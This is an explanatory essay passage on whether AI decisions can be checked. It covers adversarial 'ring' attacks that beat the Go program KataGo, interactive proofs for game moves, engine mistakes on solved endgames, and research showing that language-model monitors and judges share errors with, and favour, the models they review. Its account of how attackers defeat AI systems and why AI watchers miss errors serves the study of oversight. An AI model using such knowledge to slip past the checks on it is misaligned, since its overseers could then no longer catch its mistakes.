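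In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against newly trained attackers, with the defender at 65,536 visits each time. The first was the developer's own, after another year of training on ring positions. The attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 version. For the second, the researchers alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds, and the final attacker won 42% of games. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, the type behind most language models, to test whether the old design caused the weakness. A ring attack beat that program in 78% of games.

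These defences made new attacks harder to find, and blocking any one known attack took little computation compared with finding it. Another attacker trained against the nine-round defender won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Still, none of the three defences held against every new attacker, and Tseng and colleagues point out that amateurs easily learn to defend against rings.

The years of victories gave no warning because the 3/*n* rule assumes that trials arise by chance, whereas an attacker chooses them. If a losing line of play comes up once in a billion ordinary games, a record of such games will almost never include it, but someone who knows the line can play it every time. In Freivalds' test, by contrast, the checker makes the random choices.

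### When a record is enough

A defender of measured records can reply that both records were correct. KataGo did beat the people who played it in the ordinary way, and Waymo's cars do have fewer injury crashes on city streets. The mistake was to treat an average measured under particular conditions as a guarantee about every case.

Bau's warning about a changing world still applies, but the world only has to stay roughly the same while people rely on the record. His other condition for relying on tests alone, that the program has few possible inputs, is too strict for averages. A few thousand random trials estimate an average equally well whether there are a million possible inputs or 2^1000, just as a pollster doesn't have to question most of a country. The number of inputs does matter to someone who needs the program to handle every one correctly.

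Some people only need to know the average. An insurer that covers thousands of robotaxis on familiar streets pays for all their crashes, so a good estimate of the crash rate lets it set a price without knowing why a particular car braked. A hospital choosing between two programs that sort routine scans is in a similar position if doctors catch the errors later. In both cases the programs make many similar decisions, no single error is ruinous, and mistakes come to light soon enough for someone to notice that the rate has changed.

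A road worker behind a line of cones learns little from the insurer's average, because her safety depends on how the cars behave at closures. For cases like hers, the developer has to collect a separate record under those conditions, preferably with a person ready to take over. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Where opponents search for failures, Tseng and colleagues suggest instead measuring how much computation it takes to train an attacker that wins. This measures the relevant danger, although the figure can fall when someone invents a better method of attack.

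## Can a single move or decision be checked?

Nobody can tell from a record of past games whether the next move will be a blunder. To check a single move, a person needs an exact definition of a correct move and evidence that this move meets it. Chess and similar games have such a definition, but the evidence is much harder to get.

### Game value and correct moves

The value of a position is the result when both sides play perfectly, and a person with enough time could find it by working backwards from the end of the game. In one simple game, two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. If no counters remain, the player to move has already lost. If one or two remain, the player to move takes them all and wins. If three remain, every move leaves one or two, so the opponent wins. Four and five are wins because the player to move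 can leave three, and six is a loss.

In general, a position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. It is a loss if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. Any other position is a draw. Every chess position, including the starting position, has one of these three values, but the game is far too large for anyone to work back to the start by brute force.

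A move is correct if it keeps the value of the position. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) counts a move as a mistake if it turns a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. From five counters, taking two is correct and taking one is a mistake. From six, both moves are correct because the position is already lost.

Chess players expect more of a good move than the exact definition requires. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) points out that in many drawn positions one player is a single mistake away from losing. By the exact definition, a move that puts a player in that danger is as correct as one that keeps the draw safe. A player in a won position could also shuffle the same piece back and forth, making only correct moves but never winning. The usual remedy is to calculate how many moves away the win is and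 require moves that bring it closer.

### What a proof of a winning move contains

Suppose White plays a chess move and claims that it wins by force. Showing a line of play that ends in checkmate wouldn't prove this, because Black may have had a better reply along the way. Similarly, *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) reports a computer proof that perfect play in Othello ends in a draw, and gives one perfect game of 60 moves. A reader can't tell from the moves alone that they are perfect, because the proof is the computation behind them, which covers what happens when a player departs from them.

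A full certificate is a strategy that gives White a move in every position that can arise. It needs only one winning move for White in each position, but it must cover every legal reply by Black. A chess position offers roughly 35 legal moves. Suppose the claimed win takes ten more half-moves (single moves by one player), starting with Black's reply. Black then chooses five times, so the certificate contains about 35^5, or 52 million, lines. A computer that checks a million lines a second would finish in under a minute. If the win takes 80 half-moves, Black chooses 40 times and the certificate contains about 10^62 lines, too many for any computer to read.

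Different lines of play often reach the same position, so a certificate organized by positions is shorter than one organized by lines. Takizawa estimates that Othello has about 10^58 possible games but only about 10^28 possible positions. That is still far too many positions to check one by one.

Certifying a move in a drawn position takes two strategies. One shows that the player can still hold the draw after the move. The other shows that the opponent could have held the draw before it, since otherwise the player has given up a win.

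### The fable of the chessmaster

An interactive proof can sometimes replace a certificate that is too long to read. *The Fable of the Chessmaster* (2006), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, retells a story he learned from his colleague Steven Rudich. A bearded man claims to be God and offers to prove it at chess. He beats Garry Kasparov, but the crowd concludes only that he is good at chess. He then claims that beating him when he plays White is mathematically impossible. A bystander objects that there are more sequences of moves than atoms in the universe, so even if the man won every day for a century, some untried sequence might still defeat him.

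The crowd can check the claim, although the bystander thinks they can't and is right about the record. They can ask a short series of random questions, each following up on the last answer. A man who knows enough can answer them all if White has a winning strategy, but the crowd will almost certainly catch him in a contradiction if White has none. Aaronson adds that interaction matters, because theorists conjecture that if the man could only lecture, his proof would take longer than the age of the universe.

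The result behind the fable is Shamir's theorem, IP = PSPACE, which says that the problems whose answers can be checked by interactive proof (IP) are exactly the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory (PSPACE). László Babai's *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* (1990) describes how quickly it came about. On December 13, 1989, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan announced by e-mail a method that lets a prover establish, among other things, how many solutions a logical formula has. Babai guesses that at least a dozen people then raced to extend it. Shamir won on December 26 with an e-mail that stated the theorem in its subject line.

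### Turning a game into arithmetic

The main step is to replace the game with a polynomial, an expression built from variables by adding and multiplying. In a small example game, White picks *x* and then Black picks *y*, each either 0 or 1, and White wins if at least one is 1. White can force a win by picking 1.

Rao (2024), in *Lecture 18*, gives the translation from logic. "Not *x*" becomes 1 − *x*, "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy*, and "*x* or *y*" becomes 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). If the variables are 0 or 1, each expression equals 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it is false. White's winning condition, "*x* or *y*", therefore becomes

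*x* + *y* − *xy*.

White has to win whichever number Black picks, so we multiply the expression for *y* = 0 by the expression for *y* = 1, which gives *x* × 1 = *x*. White needs only one winning option, so we then add the values for *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, which gives 0 + 1 = 1. The total is above zero exactly when White can force a win.

With four possible games, the verifier could simply do this sum. In a long game she can't, so she questions the prover about one variable at a time:

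1. The prover claims that the total is 1. She asks for the expression with *x* left open and Black's choice already multiplied out. The prover answers "*x*". She checks that the values for 0 and 1 add up to 1.
2. She picks a random number for *x*, say 7. The prover's answer implies that the expression equals 7 there. She asks for the original expression with *x* = 7 and *y* left open, and the prover answers "7 − 6*y*". She checks that the values for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1, which are 7 and 1, multiply to 7.
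3. She picks a random number for *y*, say 3. The prover's last answer gives 7 − 18 = −11. She puts 7 and 3 into the original expression herself and gets 7 + 3 − 21 = −11, so she accepts.

Setting *x* to 7 has no meaning in the game, but it helps her catch false claims. Suppose the rules change so that White wins only if both numbers are 1. The expression is now *xy*, and the true total is 0 because Black can always pick 0. If a prover claims a total of 1, the honest answer to the first question, 0, fails the check. Suppose he answers "*x*" again, which passes. When she picks 7, he is committed to the value 7, while the true value is still 0. The honest next answer, 7*y*, would fail, because 0 × 7 is not 7. He instead invents "1 + 6*y*", which passes, because 1 × 7 = 7. She then picks 3 for *y*. His expression gives 19 but the original gives 7 × 3 = 21, so she rejects his claim.

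Each lie forces the prover into another one, until he makes a claim that the verifier can check without help. He avoids being caught only if she picks a number at which his false expression agrees with the true one. Two different straight lines meet at most once, and two different parabolas at most twice. If she picks each number at random from 0 to 100 and rejects any answer with higher powers than the true one could have, a liar gets through this game at most 3 times in 101, and almost never if she picks from a billion billion numbers.

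Longer games cause another problem, because each choice by Black multiplies two expressions together, which can double the highest power. After 40 such choices, a variable could have an exponent of over a trillion. Because squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, the prover in Rao's version replaces *x*² with *x* as the calculation goes along, and the verifier asks extra random questions to check that he does this honestly. Shamir's original solution renamed the variables instead. The numbers also grow too long to write down, so both sides work with remainders after division by a large prime.

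Describing a chess move takes about 12 variables that are each 0 or 1, six for the square the piece leaves and six for the square it reaches. Eighty half-moves therefore take almost a thousand variables. The number of questions in Rao's version grows with about half the square of the number of variables, which here is nearly half a million, and a full encoding would need many more variables to keep track of the pieces. The interrogation would be long, though still far shorter than going through 10^62 lines.

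### What the interrogation requires

The theorem needs a bound on the length of the game. The blog post *Heh* considers an alien who claims to play perfect chess on a board with *n* rows and *n* columns. Without a limit on the number of moves, the problem probably lies outside PSPACE, and questioning a single alien may not be enough. If a game must end after a number of moves that grows only moderately with the board, Shamir's theorem applies. (Babai reports that two provers who can't communicate would be enough even without the limit.)

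The prover must also know exact values. To evaluate an expression at *x* = 7, it has to combine contributions from the entire game, including lines of play that no sensible player would consider, so knowing how to win is not enough.

Couillard, Czerner and colleagues (2023), in *Making IP = PSPACE Practical*, showed that a real program that can solve a problem can also act as the prover. Their solver stores logical formulas as compact diagrams, and the steps it already takes to solve a problem produce the polynomials the verifier needs. On a set of standard problems, responding to the verifier took about 2.8 times as long as solving. On the largest version of a game of placing dominoes in a row, the solver found the answer and proved it in 25 seconds, and the verifier needed about one second. An older solver that writes out conventional proofs took 80 minutes and produced a proof of more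 than 7 gigabytes, which took almost an hour and a half to check. The faster method has a chance of error, here at most about six in ten billion. The prover may still need exponential time on harder problems, so the method doesn't make chess easier to solve.

Even a successful interrogation tests only the position it starts from. A commenter on Aaronson's post pointed out that some trick might force a win from the opening position alone, whereas God should play perfectly from any position. A reader of *Heh* suggested making the alien prove a claim after every move of a real game. The reply was that a losing player can steer the game toward easier positions. If Black must choose between an easy game and a hard one, both lost for Black, an alien playing Black can choose the easy one and prove at every turn that it is losing. It never has to show that it knows how White wins the hard one.

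Both posts propose testing random positions. Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow proved that for the hardest problems in PSPACE, which include some board games on boards of any size, there is a way to draw random examples so that anyone who can judge most of them correctly can be used to judge any example, by asking them a few carefully chosen questions. The crowd can draw positions this way and demand an interactive proof for each. Success in ordinary games doesn't carry over to every position, as KataGo's defeats showed. The random positions have to be drawn by the theorem's method, which is unrelated to the positions players usually reach.

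### Why engines can't prove their moves

A chess engine can't take the bearded man's place, because it plays without exact values for its positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver et al., 2017) reports that AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained through self-play, searched about 80,000 positions per second. In a minute it could search 4.8 million, less than a tenth of the number of lines in a certificate for a win ten half-moves deep. Its opponent Stockfish searched 70 million per second, which is also far too slow for 10^62 lines.

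Engines therefore look only some number of moves ahead and then estimate who is winning. An engine recommends the move with the highest estimate among those it examined. Its recommendation is very good evidence that the move is good, since the program beats every human, but it isn't a proof that a verifier could check. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) likewise notes that engines offer no absolute guarantee of the quality of most of their moves.

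Some of these estimates are demonstrably wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for contradictions in the free engine Leela Chess Zero, which follows AlphaZero's design. Rotating a board with no pawns and no castling doesn't change who is winning, and neither does playing the only legal move. They had Leela rate positions from −1 (lost) to 1 (won) before and after such changes. Among 200,000 positions without pawns, rotating or mirroring the board shifted the rating by more than 0.05 in 20% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. In one master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After the move was played, the estimate fell to zero because White could now force mate.

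A contradiction proves that at least one of two ratings is wrong, but not which one. Finding no contradiction proves much less, because a program that rated every position as a draw would pass all of these tests. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the contradictions by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A search designed to find contradictions found up to nine times more than random sampling did.

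### What can be checked exactly

Any program that knows the rules of chess can check whether a move is legal and can verify a short forced mate, because the proof is small. But the engine playing the game may miss the mate. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, describe a position from a game between Leela and Stockfish in which White can force checkmate in five moves. Leela examined more than a million positions without finding it, because its network had directed the search elsewhere. Engines that search more evenly would typically find it almost at once.

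Chess players can also look up the exact value of any position with seven or fewer pieces, including the kings. Programmers built these endgame tables by working backwards from checkmate, as in the game with the counters. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, revoof announced the first free set, which anyone can consult on the chess site Lichess. According to *Can We Solve Chess One Day* (2010), the tables overturned experts' centuries-old belief that certain endgames were drawn, and in one position, forcing a winning capture takes 517 moves.

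A table is itself the output of a program, but a checker can test each entry against the entries one move later. If the table gives a position as won in nine half-moves, some move must lead to a position lost in eight, and from there every move must lead to a position won in seven or fewer. Without these distances, two false wins could pass the check because each depended on the other.

Mathematicians distinguish three degrees of solving a whole game. A game is *ultra-weakly solved* if they know the outcome of perfect play from the starting position but not necessarily how to achieve it, *weakly solved* if they also have a strategy that achieves it from the start, and *strongly solved* if they have such a strategy for every position that can arise. Checkers is weakly solved. Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers* reports that dozens of computers worked on the problem for 18 years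 before Jonathan Schaeffer announced that perfect play leads to a draw.

Only a strong solution, which covers every position, lets someone check every move. A program with a weak solution of checkers will never lose a game played from the starting position, but the solution need not include the values of positions that the program's strategy avoids. If two other people reach one of those positions, the solution may not show whether the last move was a mistake.

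### Examining engines on solved positions

After AlphaZero beat Stockfish in 2017 with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, Lipton and Regan (2017) asked in *Truth From Zero?* how close its play was to perfect. They suggested testing it on positions with known answers, such as endgames already solved in tables and checkmate problems that had stumped other programs. They also suggested training it on games small enough to solve completely but too large for a program to work out during play.

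Haque, Wei and Müller at the University of Alberta have since run the endgame exam on Leela instead of AlphaZero. *On the Road to Perfection?* (2022) tests Leela on every non-trivial kind of ending with three or four pieces. It compares the move that Leela's network rated highest with the move Leela chose after a short search of 400 simulations. The table shows four of the endings, in which each side has a king and one other piece.

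| Ending | Positions tested | Mistakes by the network alone | Mistakes after a short search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |

In the three-piece endings, which were the easiest, the short search removed every mistake. Across the six four-piece endings tested, the network alone made a mistake in about one in 430 positions, and Leela with the short search in about one in 29,000. Longer searches removed most of the remaining mistakes, though in one example Leela needed 12,000 simulations to abandon a move that gave up the win.

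Sadmine and colleagues ran a similar test on Stockfish's network without search. In endings with a queen and rook against a single pawn, 87% of the network's mistakes in won positions came when the pawn was under attack. Human players usually just take the pawn. This shows that a network can make mistakes in positions that people find easy. Stockfish always searches when it plays, so it may not make these mistakes in a real game.

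Go has no endgame tables, because the board fills up instead of emptying, but some late positions split into separate regions that mathematicians can solve one by one and then combine. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024) tested KataGo on 120 positions in which White can win by half a point. An exact solver playing White won all 120 against KataGo. When KataGo played White with a small search, it lost 11. In one position it never found the only winning move, even with a search 2,000 times larger, and it estimated White's chance of winning at about a third, although White could force a win.

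*Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) describes versions of AlphaZero that learned to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. A check of every legal position showed that their estimates of who would win were sometimes badly wrong, and that they confidently predicted a loss in some winning positions. The errors were concentrated in positions that had rarely or never come up in training.

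Zhou and Riis chose Nim, in which players take any number of counters from one of several heaps and whoever takes the last counter wins. A move in Nim is very easy to check. The checker writes the heap sizes in binary, one under the other, and counts the 1s in each column. If every count is even, the player to move will lose against correct play, so a winning move leaves the opponent with only even counts. Heaps of 1, 2 and 3, for example, become 01, 10 and 11, with two 1s in each column. An AlphaZero-style program never learned this rule. With five heaps, its network classified 90% of positions correctly. Accuracy fell to a little over 60% with six heaps and about 50% with seven, no better than chance, even though the seven-heap program had kept improving against its earlier versions for some 400 rounds of training.

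The networks were small, and a larger one might do better. But the experiment separates two abilities that a record of wins doesn't distinguish. Zhou and Riis call a player a *champion* if it gets the best possible result from the starting position, and an *expert* if it finds a correct move in every position. A champion may succeed by steering games towards positions it handles well, so someone who wants to rely on a program's judgment of an arbitrary position needs an expert.

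### Decisions outside games

Haque, Husna and colleagues end by asking whether medicine and safety-critical engineering can learn from this work. The researchers in these studies could count mistakes because they had exact answers to compare with. Most decisions outside games have no such answers, and more computing power would not supply them.

Bail decisions are hard to check. A judge, or a program advising one, has to decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Unlike in chess, no rules list everything a released defendant might do, and no agreed score weighs a person's liberty against the risk to others. Fluri and colleagues point out that if the suspect is jailed, nobody can verify a prediction that they would have committed another crime. A court can't go back and try the other decision, as a chess analyst can with a move. People who agree on all the facts may still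 disagree on the right decision, particularly where fairness is concerned, and several answers may be acceptable. A defendant may also lose a job while in jail and still be poorer ten years later, when nobody is likely to count this against the decision.

Someone can still check whether a decision is *permitted*, which is different from whether it is *good*. A hospital's software can confirm that a prescription is below the maximum dose even if the drug is useless. A good decision may also break a rule, as when a driver crosses a solid line to avoid a child. In chess, a player can take it for granted that the moves are legal and think only about how good they are. Outside games, people often check whether a decision follows the rules because that is something they can check, and it is easy to mistake a pass for a sign that the decision is good.

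Some rules apply to pairs of decisions. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI language model, to decide on bail, and then added more crimes to the suspect's record. Sometimes this made the model more likely to grant bail. The two answers can't both be right, whatever the right answer was in either case. Newer models may well contradict themselves less often, but the test works on any model and doesn't require agreement on which defendants deserve bail. As with Leela, passing the test proves little, because a program that denied everyone bail would also pass.

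### How to settle it for a particular task

Whether a single decision can be checked depends on the task, and can be found by stating exactly what must be true for the decision to be good. For a program that plans car journeys, the claim might be that no route on the map is faster than the chosen one, given the listed travel time for each road. This claim can be checked using a certificate, in which the program labels every junction with a number of minutes, starting with 0 at the point of departure. A checker confirms for each road that the label at its end exceeds the label at its start by no more than the road's travel time. If every road passes, no route can reach the destination in less time than the destination's label. A chosen route that takes exactly that long is therefore the fastest, and the driver doesn't need to know how the program found it.

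The driver, however, probably wants the route that will be fastest this afternoon, and no certificate can cover traffic that hasn't happened yet. But other drivers will take the other roads, so by evening someone can compare the times to see whether the choice was right. Similarly, surgery or a later test often reveals whether a diagnosis was correct. In such cases a single decision can be checked, but only when it is too late to change it.

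When a bail program keeps a defendant in jail, the court can't compare the program's prediction with what the defendant would have done if released. A court could estimate how often such predictions are wrong only by releasing some of these defendants at random and counting how many commit crimes, and few courts would agree to that. Even then, the court wouldn't know whether the program was wrong about any one defendant still in jail.

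## Do the watcher and the watched make the same mistakes?

When nobody can check a decision exactly, people usually have a second program review it instead. The second program adds safety only where it errs differently from the first. Suppose the first program gets 1% of its decisions wrong. If the watcher misses 10% of those errors, 1,000 errors get through per million decisions. If the two programs tend to make the same mistakes and the watcher misses 60% of the errors, 6,000 get through.

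The miss rate in this calculation is the share of the first program's own errors that the watcher misses. A developer who tests the watcher on planted mistakes may measure a miss rate of 10% when the rate in use is 60%.

Two programs' errors are independent if knowing that one has erred doesn't change the chance that the other errs. If two programs each fail on 1% of inputs independently, they fail together on one input in 10,000. Engineers relied on this kind of arithmetic long before language models existed.

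### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In multi-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority output. By the mid-1980s the Airbus A310 had two separately written programs controlling its flaps and slats, and Swedish railway signals near Gothenburg turned red if two programs gave different outputs.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine tested whether such programs fail independently. They had 27 students at the two universities each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system that decided from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with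 each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted 28th version.

Six of the versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, by the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. One version from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a particular version from Irvine failed on all of them too. The Irvine version failed on 936 of the 1,000,000 inputs, so if their failures were independent, the two would be expected to fail together on only about 0.3 inputs (323 × 936 / 1,000,000).

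The students had made mistakes on the same parts of the problem. For example, the program had to recognize when three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot one of the two cases.

### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped develop multi-version programming, and several of his former students objected to the experiment. They argued that it was a class exercise without a proper development method, that 200 tests were too few, and that the problem was too small for the versions to differ much. Avizienis believed a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults.

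Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the 200 tests were only an entry check, because the students had already tested their own programs. The students' programs also failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The critics' main counterexample, a UCLA study of six programs, never tested whether failures were independent. Its 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programs less room to differ.

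This account of the quarrel comes from one side, but a NASA-led group that included one of the critics later ran the same kind of analysis on 20 other programs and also found that failures were not independent. Developers wrote those programs using a method close to the one the critics recommended, so it is hard to blame the original result on careless students.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment on multi-version programming, a single version failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, and a majority vote among three versions failed on about 40. Voting therefore removed more than 90% of the failures, but if the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about one input per million. Butler and Finelli of NASA argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence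 for systems that must almost never fail.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with the original specification and AI agents as the programmers. They obtained 48 programs that passed the entry check. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected. Voting again reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for one program to 131 for three, and about two-thirds of all possible trios never failed.

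### How often language models share errors

A language model that watches another resembles one of these versions, except that nobody has tried to keep its training separate. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have given 33%. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, 349 models agreed on 42% of their joint errors, compared with 13% expected by chance.

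Some wrong answers are tempting enough that they would attract even models with nothing in common. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by estimating from other models how tempting each question's wrong answers were. The 38 models in their study still shared more errors than chance would explain. The reason for a shared error makes no difference to someone relying on the watcher, because a watcher that picks the same tempting answer will approve it.

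More capable models share more of their errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found this among 130 models even when they compared only models from different developers. Their measure takes the observed agreement between two models, *o*, and the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, *e*, and computes

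(*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

The corrected agreement score is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree. The correction is necessary because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will still agree on at least 81% of questions.

More recent models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means independent errors. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time, a correlation of 0.56 means that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time. The bad case in the opening calculation is therefore realistic.

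Adding more judges doesn't help much. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, they carry about as much evidence as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. The three frontier judges count as 1.4. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), where small models made rough numerical estimates, the correlation was 0.59 and 30 models counted as 1.65. By this formula, even a million such models would count as only 1.7.

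A majority vote can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions about Colombian law, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

### Whether models judge similar models too kindly

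A judge model that makes the same mistake as the model it judges will mark the wrong answer as right. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 others' written answers to difficult questions, without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for each model's accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

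Goel and colleagues call this a correlation because they couldn't make a model less similar to its judge without changing anything else. Kim and colleagues show how it could arise even if the judge doesn't identify which answers come from related models. They used one model as the judge and marked the others against its answers. This inflated the scores of less accurate models, especially those from the same maker, because any error they shared with the judge counted as correct. It also lowered the scores of models more accurate than the judge, because they lost marks for correct answers to questions the judge got wrong.

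### Playing perfectly with a flawed program

A person can sometimes get better decisions from a fallible program without using a second program. In *Playing Chess With the Devil* (2015), Lipton and Regan imagine a simplified chess without draws. Alice has a program that plays it perfectly except in one position, where it turns a win into a loss. She doesn't know which position and can't judge positions herself, but she can try each legal move on a spare board and let the program play both sides to the end of the game.

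If the program's recommended move leads to a win for her, she plays it. If it leads to a loss but another move leads to a win, she plays the other move. If every move leads to a loss, she follows the recommendation.

Suppose first that the program errs in the position Alice is facing. It then has no errors left, so it plays every continuation perfectly. The recommended move leads to a loss and a winning move leads to a win, so Alice switches to the winning move.

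Suppose the recommended move is right and the program errs later. That error may make the right move appear to lose, but Alice will go wrong only if a losing move also appears to win. The right move can appear to lose only if the program errs when playing Alice's side, and a losing move can appear to win only if it errs when playing her opponent's. Only one player is to move in any position, so a single error can't do both.

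If her position is already lost, it doesn't matter what she plays. (The argument assumes that play never returns to an earlier position.)

The method takes a manageable amount of computation. With 35 legal moves and 80 half-moves left in the game, the program has to choose about 2,800 moves instead of one.

The method can fail when the program has two errors. In the game where players take turns removing one or two counters, the winning strategy is to leave a multiple of three. Suppose a program plays perfectly except that it takes one counter instead of two whenever five remain. This counts as two errors because five counters with Alice to move and five with Bob to move are different positions.

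Alice faces eight counters. She should take two, and the program recommends it. But when the program plays this out, Alice's side reaches five counters, errs and loses. When it plays out taking one counter instead, Bob's side reaches five counters and errs, and Alice wins. She therefore switches to the losing move. (This assumes that the program takes one counter whenever its position is lost.)

Lipton and Regan think Alice can cope with two errors if both can occur in the same, otherwise perfect, line of play. She would have to repeat her test at every position along that line, which in the chess example lengthens the test to over 100,000 moves. No single game can reach five counters twice, so two errors at five counters cannot occur in the same line of play.

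A second program helps if one of the two is perfect, even if Alice doesn't know which. Suppose the other may err in two positions and Alice has two legal moves. She plays out both moves with both programs. If the programs agree about either move, that result is right, because one of them is perfect, and she knows what to play. Lipton and Regan left open the case where the programs disagree about both moves, which can happen only if the flawed program makes an error in each line of play.

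If both programs are fallible, their agreement doesn't prove them right. Two programs with the same flaw at five counters would agree at eight counters and both lead Alice to the wrong move. Lipton and Regan suspected that she could still play perfectly if the number of errors was limited, but they didn't prove it. Real engines err in far more than two positions. Alice's method also needs a game that ends with a clear result, so a bail court couldn't use it.

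### Freestyle chess

The puzzles came from an observation about freestyle chess, in which people may consult several engines during a game. For some years, people with engines got better results than the engines alone. Some of these people were weak players, and one who won three tournaments had no chess rating. They did better partly because a person chose between the engines when they disagreed, which can work only if the engines make different mistakes.

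This advantage has probably disappeared. Even in 2015, Lipton and Regan wrote only that it had existed "at least until recently". Engines have become much stronger since then, so a weak player has fewer mistakes to catch and it is harder to tell which engine is wrong.

### What makes errors less alike

Buying the watcher from a different company, the easiest remedy, helps only a little. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.53 between models of the same family and 0.46 between models of different families on a mixed set of questions. On a harder set, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Hossain and colleagues found no advantage for frontier judges from different companies.

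Company names are also an unreliable guide to whether two models make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. The two models have no publicly stated connection. Models from the same two companies can also look independent in one study but not in another. The errors of Claude and Gemini models had a correlation of 0.12 across the 62 tasks in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), but 0.74 in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which tested forecasts.

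Combining programs from different models still works better than combining programs from copies of one. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and then combined the programs by majority vote. Overall, voting achieved about 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but less than 30% when the programs came from a single model. Changing the programming language or the wording of the request mattered much less than changing the model.

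A watcher with different training data ought to have different blind spots, but these experiments didn't isolate the effect of the data. Companies train their models on much of the same public text, so a model with truly different data may be hard to find. Changes late in training do little. In one test by Hossain and colleagues, further training lowered the average correlation by only 0.02. Knight and Leveson's students had studied at two different universities, yet every shared fault in the first analysis involved programs from both.

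Weaker models do err differently from frontier models, but a low correlation between errors is not enough to make a good watcher. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of frontier judges and of small models that anyone can download had a correlation of only 0.07, but the small models were wrong about a third of the time. Going by the averages, a small model would be wrong on roughly 43% of a frontier judge's errors, and a second frontier judge on about 50%. The small model would also reject about a third of the frontier judge's correct verdicts, compared with 6% for the second frontier judge.

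Giving the watcher different information is more promising because it can remove the cause of an error. If a car's camera can't pick out a pedestrian in fog, a second network that receives the same images will probably fail too, however different its training. A radar may still detect something in the road. Claude Code's watcher gains some independence by not seeing the agent's own arguments, though it also loses some context.

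A different kind of program can help even when it has the same information. For example, Leela missed a forced checkmate that engines with a more even search typically find. But the difference has to affect how the program reaches its decisions. Replacing KataGo's network with a transformer didn't stop the ring attacks, perhaps because the new program had also learned through self-play. Even very different programs share a specification, and Ron and colleagues traced many of the programs' joint failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of it.

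### Measuring whether a pair is independent enough

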